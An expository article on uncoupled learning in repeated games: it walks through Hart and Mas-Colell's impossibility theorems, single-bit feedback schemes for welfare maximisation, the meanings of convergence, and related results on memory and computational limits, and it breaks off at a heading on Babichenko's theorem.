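# Single-bit coordination among AI agents and the limits of uncoupled learning

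## What the agents observe, what they aim for, and what one bit can mean

Uncoupled learning is the study, in game theory, of which outcomes agents can reach when they play the same game repeatedly and each knows its own interests but not those of the others. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) defined the term in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* and proved the subject's best-known theorem, that no uncoupled rule always reaches Nash equilibrium.

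*Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011) gives a wind farm as a practical example. Each turbine disturbs the wind that reaches its neighbours, so the setting that yields the most power for one turbine may reduce the farm's total power. The turbines cannot observe each other's settings, and engineers don't understand the airflow between them well enough to write down how total power depends on all the settings. Each turbine can only try different settings and measure its own output. *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2025) proposes a scheme called SBC-PE, in which each agent also broadcasts one bit per round to indicate whether it is satisfied. Whether the older impossibility theorems also limit such agents depends on what the agents observe, which outcome they aim for, and what counts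 as reaching it.

### Games and outcomes

A finite game consists of a finite number of agents, a finite list of actions for each, and a payoff function $u_i$ for each agent $i$. A joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ specifies one action for every agent, and $u_i(a)$ is agent $i$'s payoff from it. In a repeated game, the agents play the same game in rounds. In each round, they all choose their actions at once and then receive their payoffs. Agents may randomise, so an agent's strategy in a given round is the probability it puts on each of its actions. A learning rule turns what the agent has observed so far into its strategy for the next round.

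Marden and colleagues scale all payoffs, without loss of generality, to be at least 0 and below 1, which lets them turn payoffs into probabilities. The prisoner's dilemma below uses the same scale, with agent 1's payoff first in each cell.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.25, 0.95 |
| Agent 1 defects | 0.95, 0.25 | 0.3, 0.3 |

A joint action is a Nash equilibrium if no agent gains by changing its own action alone. Mutual cooperation fails the test, because an agent that switches to defection gets 0.95 instead of 0.8. Lone defection fails too: the cooperator can raise its 0.25 to 0.3 by defecting as well. Only mutual defection passes. Randomising adds no further equilibrium here, since defection pays more whatever the other agent does. (Some games have no equilibrium in single actions, only in randomised strategies. Game theorists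 call those mixed equilibria.)

An outcome is Pareto-efficient if every change that makes one agent better off makes another worse off. Mutual cooperation is efficient. The two outcomes with a lone defector look unfair, but they are also efficient, because the defector already gets 0.95, the highest payoff in the game, and any change that helps the cooperator hurts the defector. Mutual defection, the game's only Nash equilibrium, is the one inefficient outcome, because mutual cooperation would give both agents 0.8 instead of 0.3.

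Welfare is a sum of payoffs, possibly with a positive weight $w_i$ on each agent:

$$W(a) = \sum_i w_i\, u_i(a).$$

With equal weights of 1, mutual cooperation has a welfare of 1.6, lone defection 1.2 and mutual defection 0.6. A joint action with the highest welfare is always Pareto-efficient, since a change that helped one agent and hurt nobody would raise the sum. But a Pareto-efficient outcome need not have the highest welfare. Lone defection is Pareto-efficient, yet its welfare is lower than that of mutual cooperation. If agent 1's weight exceeds about 3.7 times agent 2's, welfare is highest when agent 1 defects alone. Some Pareto-efficient outcomes don't maximise welfare under any weights. In a game with three outcomes that pay (0.9, 0), (0, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.4), the even split is Pareto-efficient, but one of the other two outcomes always has a larger weighted sum.

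Papers in this field often use "Pareto optimal" or "efficient" to mean that an outcome maximizes welfare, the sum of the agents' payoffs. Papers by Marden and colleagues and by Kiremitci and colleagues, for example, have Pareto optimality in their titles but prove theorems about welfare. Welfare depends on the scale of each agent's payoffs, while Pareto efficiency depends only on how each agent ranks the outcomes. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) uses this difference in a proof. An agent that follows the common rule, but feeds it inflated payoffs for its favourite outcome and deflated payoffs for the rest, can move the maximum of the sum to that outcome.

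An outcome is individually rational if it gives each agent at least what that agent could guarantee itself alone. In the example the guarantee is 0.3, because defection always yields at least that much, while cooperation can yield as little as 0.25. If only one agent defects, the other gets less than its guarantee. Mutual cooperation is the only outcome that is both efficient and individually rational, and with equal weights it also maximises welfare. But if agent 1 has a weight of 4, the outcome that maximises welfare is no longer individually rational for agent 2.

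A theorem about reaching Nash equilibrium therefore doesn't, by itself, show whether agents can reach an efficient outcome. A rule that always found the equilibrium would leave these two agents with a welfare of 0.6, and a proof that no rule always finds it wouldn't rule out a rule that always reaches a welfare of 1.6. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) starts from the same classic observation that neither property implies the other. It proves that the mixed equilibria to which certain simple uncoupled rules can converge are all efficient in a "strategic" sense, which is narrower than the Pareto efficiency meant here.

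### From full knowledge to a single bit

When every agent knows every payoff function, the agents can calculate the target. Hart and Mas-Colell give the example of a process that moves straight toward the game's equilibrium from any starting point and always reaches it. But the equilibrium's position depends on everyone's payoffs, so each agent's moves do too.

An uncoupled rule rules out that dependence. The agent may know its own payoff function and see what the others do, but its behaviour may not depend on the others' payoff functions. For play in rounds, Marden and colleagues write agent $i$'s strategy as

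$$p_i(t) = F_i\big(a(0), \dots, a(t-1);\, u_i\big).$$

Hart and Mas-Colell defend the restriction by arguing that other people's actions are much easier to observe than their reasons. Under this restriction, an agent that has the same payoff function in two games and sees the same play must behave the same way in both. Their proof uses this consequence repeatedly.

A small change to the example brings this out. Suppose agent 2 received 0.9, and not 0.25, for cooperating against a defector. Welfare at that outcome would be 1.85, the highest in the game, and agent 1 ought to defect. Yet nothing in agent 1's own payoffs has changed. If agent 2 happens to cooperate in every round of both games, an uncoupled agent 1 has no means of telling them apart, although one calls for cooperation and the other for defection. Any hint has to come through agent 2's behaviour. (Special families of games give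 the hint away for free. In a two-player zero-sum game each agent's gain is the other's loss, so an agent that knows its own payoff function knows the other's as well. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules do reach equilibrium in such families.)

Completely uncoupled rules, also known as payoff-based rules, allow less still:

$$p_i(t) = F_i\big(\{a_i(\tau),\, u_i(a(\tau))\}_{\tau<t}\big).$$

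The agent remembers its own actions and the payoffs that followed. It does not see what other agents did, and it has no payoff table showing what another action would have earned. It does not need to know that other agents exist. With bit-only feedback, the agent receives a yes or a no instead of the number $u_i(a(\tau))$.

The table shows what agent 1 has to go on after a round in which it cooperated and agent 2 defected.

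| Information | What agent 1 knows after the round |
|---|---|
| Full knowledge | All eight payoffs in the game, and that agent 2 defected |
| Uncoupled | Its own four payoffs, and that agent 2 defected |
| Completely uncoupled | That it cooperated and received 0.25 |
| Bit-only | That it cooperated and was not satisfied |

Where the agents end up depends on what their learning rule aims for as well as on what they observe. H. Peyton Young's *Learning by trial and error* (2009) describes an agent that occasionally tries a new action and drops it if the payoff does not improve, with extra steps for when the other agents have changed their behaviour. This rule leads to Nash equilibrium behaviour in generic games that have a pure equilibrium, so in the running example it leads to mutual defection. Pradelski and Young later designed a variant that selects the best equilibrium. The overview *Uncoupled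 Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013) lists it as the only completely uncoupled rule then known to guarantee an efficient pure equilibrium. "Efficient" there means the best among the equilibria, and the example has only one, so the variant also leads to mutual defection. The rule of Marden and colleagues uses no more information than these two, but it leads to mutual cooperation because it has a different target.

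### Three meanings of "a single bit"

Under bit-only feedback, an agent acts and then sees a bit instead of its payoff. The bit tells it only whether it is satisfied, for instance whether its payoff cleared some threshold. How informative the bit is depends on that threshold. At 0.2, both agents in the example are satisfied whatever happens, so the bit is worthless. At 0.9, an agent is satisfied only as a lone defector, so no joint action satisfies both. At 0.5, an agent is satisfied exactly when the *other* agent cooperates, and its own action makes no difference to its own bit. The bit therefore doesn't show the extra 0.15 for defecting against a cooperator, which is what makes mutual cooperation unstable. Measured in bits, every outcome is a Nash equilibrium, and mutual cooperation is the only one that satisfies both agents, but an agent's bit gives it no direct reason to prefer either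 action.

Each agent sees its own payoff as a number and broadcasts to the others a 1 or a 0 that depends on that number. In SBC-PE, for example, the chance of a 1 rises with the agent's payoff. Each agent sees everybody's bits, but not the others' actions or payoffs.

Such a bit carries information about the sender's payoffs. Suppose agent 2 sends a 1 with probability equal to its payoff. While agent 1 defects and agent 2 cooperates, agent 2 sends a 1 in about a quarter of the rounds of the original game and about nine tenths of the rounds of the changed one. Agent 1's payoffs and the play are the same in both games, so only the bits differ. If agent 1 reacts to them, its behaviour depends on agent 2's payoff function, a dependence that Hart and Mas-Colell's definition excludes. By a standard bound on sampling error (Hoeffding's inequality), about 740 repeats of one joint action are enough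 to estimate the sender's payoff from the bits to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence.

A rule that uses a broadcast bit is not uncoupled, so a theorem whose proof needs uncoupledness does not automatically apply to it. Two uncoupled agents that watch each other could still send messages through their actions, for example by agreeing to treat "defect, then cooperate" as a 1. But sending such messages lowers their payoffs, and reading them requires memory. A separate channel avoids the loss of payoff. Hart and Mas-Colell half-jokingly proposed a conservation law for coordination, under which some coordination must be in either the equilibrium concept or the learning process, and a broadcast bit puts it in the learning process.

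The receivers' gain also depends on the sender's honesty. Suppose the group settles on the joint action after which both agents most often send a 1. If agent 2 sends a 1 only after defecting against a cooperator, the group will settle on that outcome, provided agent 1 sends a 1 at least occasionally. Agent 2 then gets 0.95 and agent 1 gets 0.25.

In the rule of Marden and colleagues, each agent has a one-bit mood, either content or discontent. A content agent nearly always repeats its usual action, while a discontent one picks at random. Agents do not send their moods to each other, and the rule is completely uncoupled. Kiremitci and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks*, make the same distinction between a state that an agent keeps to itself and a signal that it sends.

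An agent's mood can still affect other agents through their payoffs. In the original game, a cooperator stuck at 0.25 tends to turn discontent and act at random, so the defector's payoff jumps between 0.95 and 0.3. In the changed game, the cooperator gets 0.9 and tends to stay put, so the defector's payoff holds steady. This works only if agents can affect each other's payoffs, which is why Marden and colleagues require interdependence, meaning that any group smaller than the whole can change the payoff of some agent outside it. Menon and Baras, in *A Distributed Learning Algorithm with Bit-valued Communications for Multi-agent Welfare Optimization*, modify that rule so that agents send each other their moods as bits. According to Kiremitci and Sayin, these messages let Menon and Baras replace interdependence with a weaker condition, that the agents form one connected network when links of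 influence and links of communication both count.

### What it means to reach an outcome

Almost-sure convergence of play is the most literal kind of convergence. It means that, with probability 1, there comes a round after which the agents play the target joint action forever. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, study both this and the convergence of long-run frequencies. They find that if agents can experiment at random and remember the last two rounds, some uncoupled rules make play converge almost surely to a pure Nash equilibrium in every game that has one.

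Convergence of averages requires only that the share of rounds spent on each joint action, or the average payoff, approach the target. Play may never settle. Two agents that defect only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on cooperate in nearly all rounds in the long run, but they never stop defecting altogether. Averages can also come from a cycle. *Learning Efficient Correlated Equilibria* (Borowski, Marden and Shamma, 2015) discusses a two-player game whose only Nash equilibrium gives each player about 1/3, while a fixed rotation through six joint actions gives each about 1/2. The paper points out that the averages describe a joint strategy that the players are not following at any given moment, and that an opponent could exploit such a predictable pattern. In the running example, agents that take turns defecting alone average 0.6 each, double what they would get from mutual defection. Each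 round of that cycle is Pareto-efficient, but the average is not, since mutual cooperation would give both agents 0.8.

Stochastic stability applies to agents that never stop experimenting. Let $\varepsilon$ be the rate of experimentation and $\mu^\varepsilon(z)$ the long-run share of time that the process spends in state $z$. State $z$ is stochastically stable if $\mu^\varepsilon(z)$ stays above zero in the limit as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. If mutual cooperation is the only stochastically stable joint action, the agents cooperate almost all of the time once $\varepsilon$ is small enough and the process has run long enough.

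Reaching the good state can take a long time. A simple example is a process with one good state and one bad state, which leaves the bad state with probability $\varepsilon$ in each round and the good state with probability $\varepsilon^2$. Its long-run share of time in the good state is $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ that share is 99 per cent, and a process that starts in the bad state takes 100 rounds on average to leave it. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the share rises to 99.9 per cent and the average wait to 1,000 rounds. Kiremitci and Sayin criticise the payoff-based rules for the same reason, since less experimentation improves the guarantee but slows learning. With many agents, the exponents can be much larger than in this example, and the waits much longer.

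Regret puts the waiting time into the measure. Over $T$ rounds,

$$R_T = T \max_a W(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} W(a_t),$$

which is the welfare the group has lost by not playing the best joint action from the start. Each round of mutual defection in the example adds 1.0 to the regret, and each lone defection adds 0.4. Agents that choose at random lose 0.45 per round on average, so 100 rounds of random exploration followed by permanent cooperation cost about 45 in total, whether $T$ is a thousand or a million. A bound on expected regret holds for a definite number of rounds. It does not exclude a small chance that the agents commit to the wrong joint action and stay there, so it is no substitute for almost-sure convergence.

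Much of game theory uses "regret" for what a single agent has lost by not playing its own best fixed action. By that measure, the results in the example are reversed, with no regret for mutual defection and a regret of 0.15 per agent per round for mutual cooperation. The welfare benchmark can also vary. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026) compares welfare with that of the best equilibrium. If the agents require an exact equilibrium, the benchmark in the example is 0.6, and mutual cooperation has a regret of minus 1.0 per round.

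Authors do not always distinguish these senses. Shah and Marden use "lead to" for convergence, almost-sure convergence and stochastic stability. This makes their negative results stronger, but a positive result stated this way needs a closer look. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that uncoupled agents cannot be guaranteed to converge to Nash equilibrium. Under SBC-PE, agents with a broadcast bit have low expected regret against the highest welfare, provided the best outcome is unique. These two results are compatible because they differ in the information agents have, the target, and the sense in which agents reach it. The same three distinctions matter for any other theorem, rule or experiment, whether its result is positive or negative.

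## Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem: no uncoupled rule always reaches Nash equilibrium

Since Lloyd Shapley's work in 1964, game theorists had found a series of plausible learning rules that fail to reach the Nash equilibrium of some game. In all of these rules, agents move roughly toward better payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2003 that a limit on information is enough to cause such failures, which had seemed to come from particular ideas about rational behaviour. In their model, an agent may adjust its strategy in any smooth way, even a foolish one, as long as the adjustment doesn't depend on the other agents' payoff functions.

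### The conditions of the 2003 theorem

The agents in the theorem adjust continuously and not in rounds. Write $x_i$ for agent $i$'s strategy and $x$ for everyone's strategies together. An uncoupled rule then has the form

$$\dot{x}_i = F_i(x; u_i),$$

where the dot stands for the rate of change. Several conditions sit inside this formula. Chance plays no part in the adjustment, although the strategies are themselves probabilities. The agents have no memory, since the direction of change depends only on where they all are now. And $F_i$ stays the same when another agent's payoff function changes.

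The theorem concerns families of games in which each game has exactly one equilibrium. This makes convergence easier, because the agents don't have to settle on one of several equilibria. A rule is Nash-convergent for a family if, in every game of the family, the agents approach the equilibrium from every starting point and stay there once they are at it. Hart and Mas-Colell add two technical conditions. The functions $F_i$ must be continuously differentiable, and the equilibrium must be stable, with the agents returning to it at an exponential rate after a small push. This stability requires all eigenvalues of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives $\partial F_i/\partial x_j$ at the equilibrium, to have negative real parts.

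Under these conditions there are games $\Gamma_0$ such that no uncoupled rule is Nash-convergent for any family that contains all the games close to $\Gamma_0$. "Close" means that no payoff differs by more than some $\varepsilon$, which can be arbitrarily small. So knowing each other's payoffs to within one part in a thousand would not help the agents.

### The three-agent proof

Three agents in a ring each choose action A or B. Agent 1 wants to differ from agent 2, agent 2 from agent 3, and agent 3 from agent 1. Agent $i$'s payoffs are as follows, where the parameter $a_i$ is close to 1.

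| | Next agent plays A | Next agent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent $i$ plays A | 0 | $a_i$ |
| Agent $i$ plays B | 1 | 0 |

The base game, with all three parameters equal to 1, comes from James Jordan (1993). It has no equilibrium in single actions, because three agents in a ring with two actions can't each mismatch the next. All three agents must randomise in any equilibrium. If one played a definite action, the agent before it would have a definite best reply, and so on around the ring, which would give an equilibrium in single actions.

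So all three randomise, and an agent is willing to do that only if its two actions pay the same on average. Let $x_i$ be the probability that agent $i$ plays A. Agent $i$ is indifferent when $a_i(1-x_{i+1}) = x_{i+1}$, which gives

$$x_{i+1} = \frac{a_i}{1+a_i}.$$

This is the only equilibrium, and in it agent $i$'s payoffs determine the strategy of agent $i+1$. In the base game, everyone plays A with probability 0.5. If $a_3$ rises to 1.1, agent 1's equilibrium probability rises to about 0.524, even though agent 1's own payoffs haven't changed, and the other two stay at 0.5.

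Now suppose that some uncoupled rule is Nash-convergent for all games with parameters near 1. In the game with $a_3 = 1.1$ the agents must rest at (0.524, 0.5, 0.5), so agent 1 doesn't move there. Agent 1 has the same payoff function in the base game, so it doesn't move at that point in the base game either, although there it is away from the equilibrium. Other values of $a_3$ give other points, and together they cover every probability $y$ near 0.5:

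$$F_1(y, \tfrac12, \tfrac12;\, u_1) = 0.$$

Agent 1's adjustment is therefore zero all along its own coordinate, so $\partial F_1/\partial x_1 = 0$ at the base game's equilibrium. The same argument applies to agents 2 and 3, so the Jacobian's diagonal entries are all zero, and so is their sum, the trace.

The trace of a matrix is also the sum of its eigenvalues. Three eigenvalues with negative real parts can't add up to zero, so the equilibrium of the base game is not stable in the required sense, which contradicts the assumption. Changing $a_2$ along with $a_3$ shows in the same way that agent 1 doesn't react to agent 3 either. Only its reaction to agent 2 is left, and the Jacobian takes the form

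$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & c & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & d \\ e & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are the three cube roots of $cde$. If $cde = 1$, they are 1 and $-0.5 \pm 0.87i$. If $cde = -1$, they are $-1$ and $0.5 \pm 0.87i$. Any other nonzero product only rescales one of these two sets, so at least one eigenvalue always has a positive real part, and some small disturbances grow. (If $cde = 0$, all the eigenvalues are zero, which fails the stability condition too.)

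An uncoupled rule can fail to reach equilibrium because an agent pushed off its equilibrium strategy has no incentive to return. Both of its actions give it the same payoff when the other agents play their equilibrium strategies, and its own equilibrium strategy depends on their payoffs, which it can't see.

Uncoupled rules can also fail without indifference. In Hart and Mas-Colell's other example, two agents each choose a point in a disc, and each wants to be as close as possible to a target determined by the other's point. Near the centre, the target is twice as far from the centre as the other's point. The only equilibrium has both agents at the centre, and either would lose by moving away alone. But an uncoupled agent must move towards its best reply whenever the other stands still, since the other might be in a game where standing still is right. Near the centre, each agent therefore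 moves towards a point twice as far out as the other agent, which makes the centre unstable.

Missing the equilibrium does not hurt the agents in the ring game, where each averages 0.5 at equilibrium. In each of the six joint actions where the three agents don't all match, two agents get 1 and the third gets 0, so agents that rotated through those six would average 2/3 each.

*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* relaxes the stability condition, requiring only that agents who start near the equilibrium stay near it, even if they circle it forever. The paper gives two small games as examples. In one, another outcome is better for both agents than the mixed equilibrium, and the learning process moves away from the equilibrium. In the other, no outcome is better for both, and the process circles the equilibrium.

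The theorem also does not apply to goals other than convergence to Nash equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that uncoupled rules do reach correlated equilibria, in which a shared random signal recommends an action to each agent and no agent gains by disobeying. They also mention a rule by Dean Foster and Peyton Young that is close to Nash equilibrium most of the time but leaves infinitely often.

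### Random moves and one more round of recall

Agents could search for an equilibrium by trying joint actions at random and stopping when they reach one. This is difficult because no agent can recognise an equilibrium alone. In their 2006 paper, Hart and Mas-Colell asked how much of the past the agents must remember for such a search to work.

Play now takes place in rounds. With a recall of $R$ rounds, an agent's next move depends only on everyone's actions in the last $R$ rounds. The rule must also be stationary, meaning that it doesn't depend on the round number. Otherwise, an agent could spend the first thousand rounds encoding its payoff function in its actions, and uncoupledness would no longer be a real restriction. The agents must converge almost surely to a pure equilibrium in every game that has one.

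One round of recall is not enough. Hart and Mas-Colell prove this with a two-agent game in which each agent has three actions, α, β and γ, and every payoff is 1 or 0. The table shows who gets 1 for each pair of actions.

| | Agent 2 plays α | Agent 2 plays β | Agent 2 plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays α | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1 |
| Agent 1 plays β | Agent 2 | Agent 1 | Agent 1 |
| Agent 1 plays γ | Agent 2 | Agent 2 | Both |

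The only pure equilibrium is (γ, γ). In each of the other eight cells, exactly one agent is playing a best reply to the other. The key claim is that this agent can't move.

In the cell (α, γ), agent 1 gets 1 and can't do better. Changing agent 2's payoffs to 2 in the cells (α, γ) and (γ, α) creates a new game whose only pure equilibrium is (α, γ), so a successful rule must make agent 1 stay there. If agent 1 left with any positive probability, it would eventually leave, and play would never settle. But agent 1 has the same payoffs in both games and recalls the same single round, so it must also stay put at (α, γ) in the original game. The same argument works in every other cell, with the agents' roles swapped where necessary.

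If neither agent is playing γ, only one of them can move, so at most one arrives at γ. If exactly one agent is playing γ, the other is always playing a best reply, so it can't move to γ. The agents therefore never reach (γ, γ) from any other cell.

This game contains ties, since against γ all three actions give the other agent the same payoff. In two-agent games without such ties, one round of recall is enough. Each agent repeats its action if it was a best reply and otherwise picks at random. With three agents, one round of recall is not enough even without ties. Hart and Mas-Colell extend the mismatching ring with a third action γ, and each agent gets 6 if all three choose it. Agents with one round of recall that start at (α, β, α) never reach this equilibrium. Their payoffs add up to at most 8 in any round, while the equilibrium, which is also the outcome with the highest welfare, would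 give them 18.

A second round of recall removes the problem. Each agent follows this rule:

- If all agents have played the same joint action in both of the last two rounds, and the agent's own action is a best reply to the others, it plays that action again.
- Otherwise it picks one of its actions at random, each with the same probability.

The agents recall only the last two joint actions, so the proof treats each such pair as a state. If both joint actions are the same equilibrium, every agent repeats its action, and play stays there forever. Such a state is called absorbing. If the latest joint action is an equilibrium but the one before was different, everyone randomises, and by chance they may all repeat the equilibrium, which leads to an absorbing state. If the latest joint action is not an equilibrium and differs from the one before, everyone randomises and may reach an equilibrium.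 If both joint actions are the same but not an equilibrium, at least one agent is not giving a best reply, so it randomises and may break the repetition. From every state, the agents therefore have a positive chance of reaching an absorbing state within three rounds. Since there are finitely many states, they eventually reach an absorbing state with probability 1.

In the 3-by-3 game, the search takes about 100 rounds on average. With ten agents, three actions each and a single equilibrium, it takes about $3^{20}$, or 3.5 billion, because the group has to hit the equilibrium by chance twice in a row. Hart and Mas-Colell class the rule as exhaustive search and doubt that a more sensible rule would work. Even forbidding agents to play their currently worst action would prevent convergence in Jordan's game.

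### A yes-or-no test that each agent runs alone

The two-round rule already contains something like a satisfaction bit. After a repetition, each agent asks itself "am I best-replying?" and acts on the yes or no. It doesn't send the answer to anyone. But a no makes it randomise, which breaks the pattern, and the others see that. To run the test, the agent must know its own payoff function, because it has to work out what its other actions would have paid. It must also see the others' actions, both to compute its best reply and to notice the repetition. (Agents that see only their own payoffs can do neither, and they face a theorem of their own.)

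The proof still works if each agent applies a different private yes-or-no test to the joint action, as long as at least one joint action passes every agent's test. The same rule then settles, with probability 1, on a joint action that passes them all. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-reply test leads to mutual defection, but a satisfaction threshold of 0.5 leads to mutual cooperation, and the rule is still uncoupled. With a threshold of 0.2, the agents are as likely to stop at mutual defection as anywhere else, and with a threshold of 0.9, they search forever.

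Nash equilibrium suits this kind of search because it can be split into one condition per agent, which that agent can check privately. Maximum welfare can't be split this way, because whether a joint action has the largest sum of payoffs depends on everyone's payoffs at once. A fixed threshold is only a guess at what the group can achieve.

### What memory adds

When a game has only mixed equilibria, the agents need more memory, and the kind of memory matters. With long enough recall, uncoupled agents can make the long-run frequencies of their actions converge to an approximate equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell show that no finite recall can do the same for the probabilities the agents use in each round. Suppose the agents recall the last $R$ rounds, and all of them show the same joint action. In one game this happened by chance, and agent 1 should keep randomising. In another game that joint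 action is the only equilibrium, and agent 1 should almost always repeat its action. Agent 1 can't tell which game it is playing, because its own payoffs and the rounds it recalls are the same in both.

A more flexible kind of finite memory solves this. Each agent has a fixed number of internal states, which it can use to store any information, not just the last few rounds. In Hart and Mas-Colell's construction, the agents search as before. Once the pattern of play passes every agent's test, each agent switches to a second mode, in which it permanently plays the mixed strategy it has found. It must remember that the search is over, because it can't reliably infer this from a window of recent actions.

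Internal states help in continuous time as well. Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, study uncoupled rules with auxiliary states, which are quantities that an agent tracks in addition to its strategy. One example is a smoothed record $z_i$ of the payoffs $p_i$ that the agent's actions have earned. The difference $p_i - z_i$ indicates whether payoffs are rising or falling, so the agent can respond to predicted payoffs as well as current ones. Earlier rules of this type converge to the mixed equilibrium of the game that Hart and Mas-Colell used as a counterexample. The strategies still contribute nothing to the trace of the Jacobian, but the auxiliary states add diagonal entries that can be negative.

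Toonsi and Shamma prove that if a finite game has an isolated equilibrium in which every agent puts positive probability on all its actions, then under a mild regularity condition some uncoupled rule with auxiliary states makes that equilibrium locally stable. The same rule works for all sufficiently similar games, but they show that no single rule works for every game. To do so, they construct two four-agent games with identical payoff matrices, one in which the agents form a ring and one in which they form two separate pairs. For any rule, the Jacobians at the two games' mixed equilibria have determinants of opposite sign, so a rule that is stable at one equilibrium is unstable at the other.

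Some of these rules also behave strangely. In a game where two agents each get 1 for choosing the same action and 0 otherwise, Toonsi and Shamma stabilise the mixed equilibrium, which gives each agent an average of only 0.5. When their agent 1 is on its own and faces a constant payoff of 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, it ends up playing the second. They show that the usual learning rules must include an auxiliary part that is unstable by itself to stabilise this equilibrium. When agents see only the payoffs they receive, Toonsi and Shamma prove convergence with positive probability, but not with certainty.

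*Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, November 2026) shows how much memory is needed in games where two agents play quantum states. Each round, Alice receives a physical copy of Bob's state, and her best reply is its transpose, which no physical device can produce from an unknown state. In a family of four such games, any memoryless rule that leaves all four equilibria undisturbed never changes Alice's strategy. Two classical bits of memory are enough to avoid this. Alice stores a guess about which of the four states Bob is playing and tests it on each new copy, keeping it after a yes and moving to the next after a no. By their bound, she needs at most six tests on average to reach the right guess. If Bob's state can be any pure state of a qubit, no finite memory is enough.

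### Impossibility without uncoupledness

In *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues keep Hart and Mas-Colell's ban on chance and memory but let the agents know everything about each other. They prove that even then, some games have no continuous rule that leads to Nash equilibrium from every starting point.

Their example is a two-agent game with three actions each, due to Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens. Its equilibria form a closed loop in the space of mixed strategies, which has no holes. The whole space could flow steadily into the loop only if the two had the same basic shape, just as a drumskin can't be shrunk onto its rim without tearing. So some starting points must lead elsewhere. The result extends to approximate equilibria, with an error of up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1, for a set of games with positive measure. It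 doesn't apply to agents that move at random. Milionis and colleagues note that Hart and Mas-Colell's 2006 rules appear to contradict the result, and explain that those rules use random moves. The journal version, *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023), concludes that Nash equilibrium is an incomplete description of how agents may behave in the long run.

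The obstacle depends heavily on what the agents are trying to reach. One joint action in the Kohlberg–Mertens game gives both agents 1, the highest possible payoff. If the agents aimed for the highest welfare, their target would be a single point, and the obstacle would not arise because a space without holes can shrink to a point.

In games without coincidences in their payoffs, a rule can also converge exactly by picking one equilibrium and moving straight toward it. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) add in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that this works even in degenerate games if each path only has to end at some equilibrium. The topological theorem doesn't rule this out because it assumes a stricter, uniform kind of convergence. But the rule requires finding an equilibrium first, which is the standard hard problem of the complexity class PPAD, and computer scientists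 know no fast algorithm for it.

Biggar and colleagues conjecture that this difficulty is general. A rule is locally tractable if the agents can compute each step quickly, even if they need an astronomical number of steps. Under the conjecture, a locally tractable rule that reaches Nash equilibrium in every game exists only if all PPAD problems have fast algorithms. They prove this for the straight-line rule, and they prove a weaker result for any rule with an easily computed measure of progress that improves at every step. The full conjecture remains open. They show that it may stay open for a while because a rule can look like an ordinary, uninformative learning process at every point a fast algorithm checks and still converge to equilibrium.

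Maximizing welfare doesn't face this obstacle in games small enough to write out in full, because anyone with the whole payoff table can find the highest sum of payoffs in one pass. Agents that aim for welfare are limited more by not knowing each other's payoffs than by a lack of computing power.

### Which conditions a one-bit scheme breaks

The 2003 theorem doesn't cover one-bit schemes that aim for the highest welfare, because it is about Nash equilibrium. Most such schemes also use random moves and some memory, which the theorem doesn't cover either. These schemes can still fail, however. Hart and Mas-Colell's proofs compare games that look the same to one agent, and the same method can be used to show that some schemes can't reach the highest welfare.

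Three games are enough to show this. The first is the prisoner's dilemma used so far, where mutual cooperation is best. The second is the variant in which agent 2 gets 0.9 for cooperating when agent 1 defects, so agent 1 should defect. In the third, agent 2 keeps its payoffs from the second game, but agent 1 gets 0.99 from mutual cooperation and 0 from every other outcome. Mutual cooperation is best again, with a combined payoff of 1.79.

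Suppose that a stationary uncoupled rule with finite recall always settles for good on the highest welfare, whatever the agents have played before. After a long run of mutual cooperation, agent 1 must keep cooperating in the first game, or play would never settle, and agent 2 must keep cooperating in the third game for the same reason. In the second game, agent 1 has the same payoffs as in the first and agent 2 has the same payoffs as in the third, so both keep cooperating, and their welfare stays at 1.6 forever instead of reaching 1.85. Two rounds of recall were enough for pure Nash equilibrium, but here a longer recall doesn't help, because the run of cooperation can be as long as the recall.

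An uncoupled scheme must therefore relax some requirement. Marden and colleagues give up permanent convergence and aim for stochastic stability instead. An agent with bit-only feedback has even less information than an uncoupled agent, so it too must rely on random moves, memory or a weaker goal.

A broadcast bit is the only device here that breaks uncoupledness, but it is useful only with memory. Agent 2 gets 0.8 from mutual cooperation in all three games, so agent 1 can't learn which game it is in from the bits agent 2 sends during a run of cooperation. It can learn this only from the bits agent 2 sends while agent 1 defects. If agent 1 recalls only the last few rounds, it will have lost those bits by the end of a long run of cooperation, but it can keep their information by keeping a tally for each joint action.

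Even then, the guarantee for SBC-PE covers none of the games in the three-agent proof, because it requires a unique best outcome. In the mismatching ring, the highest welfare is 1 plus the largest of the three parameters, and at least two joint actions always tie for it.

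## Babichenko's theorem: agents that see only their own payoffs

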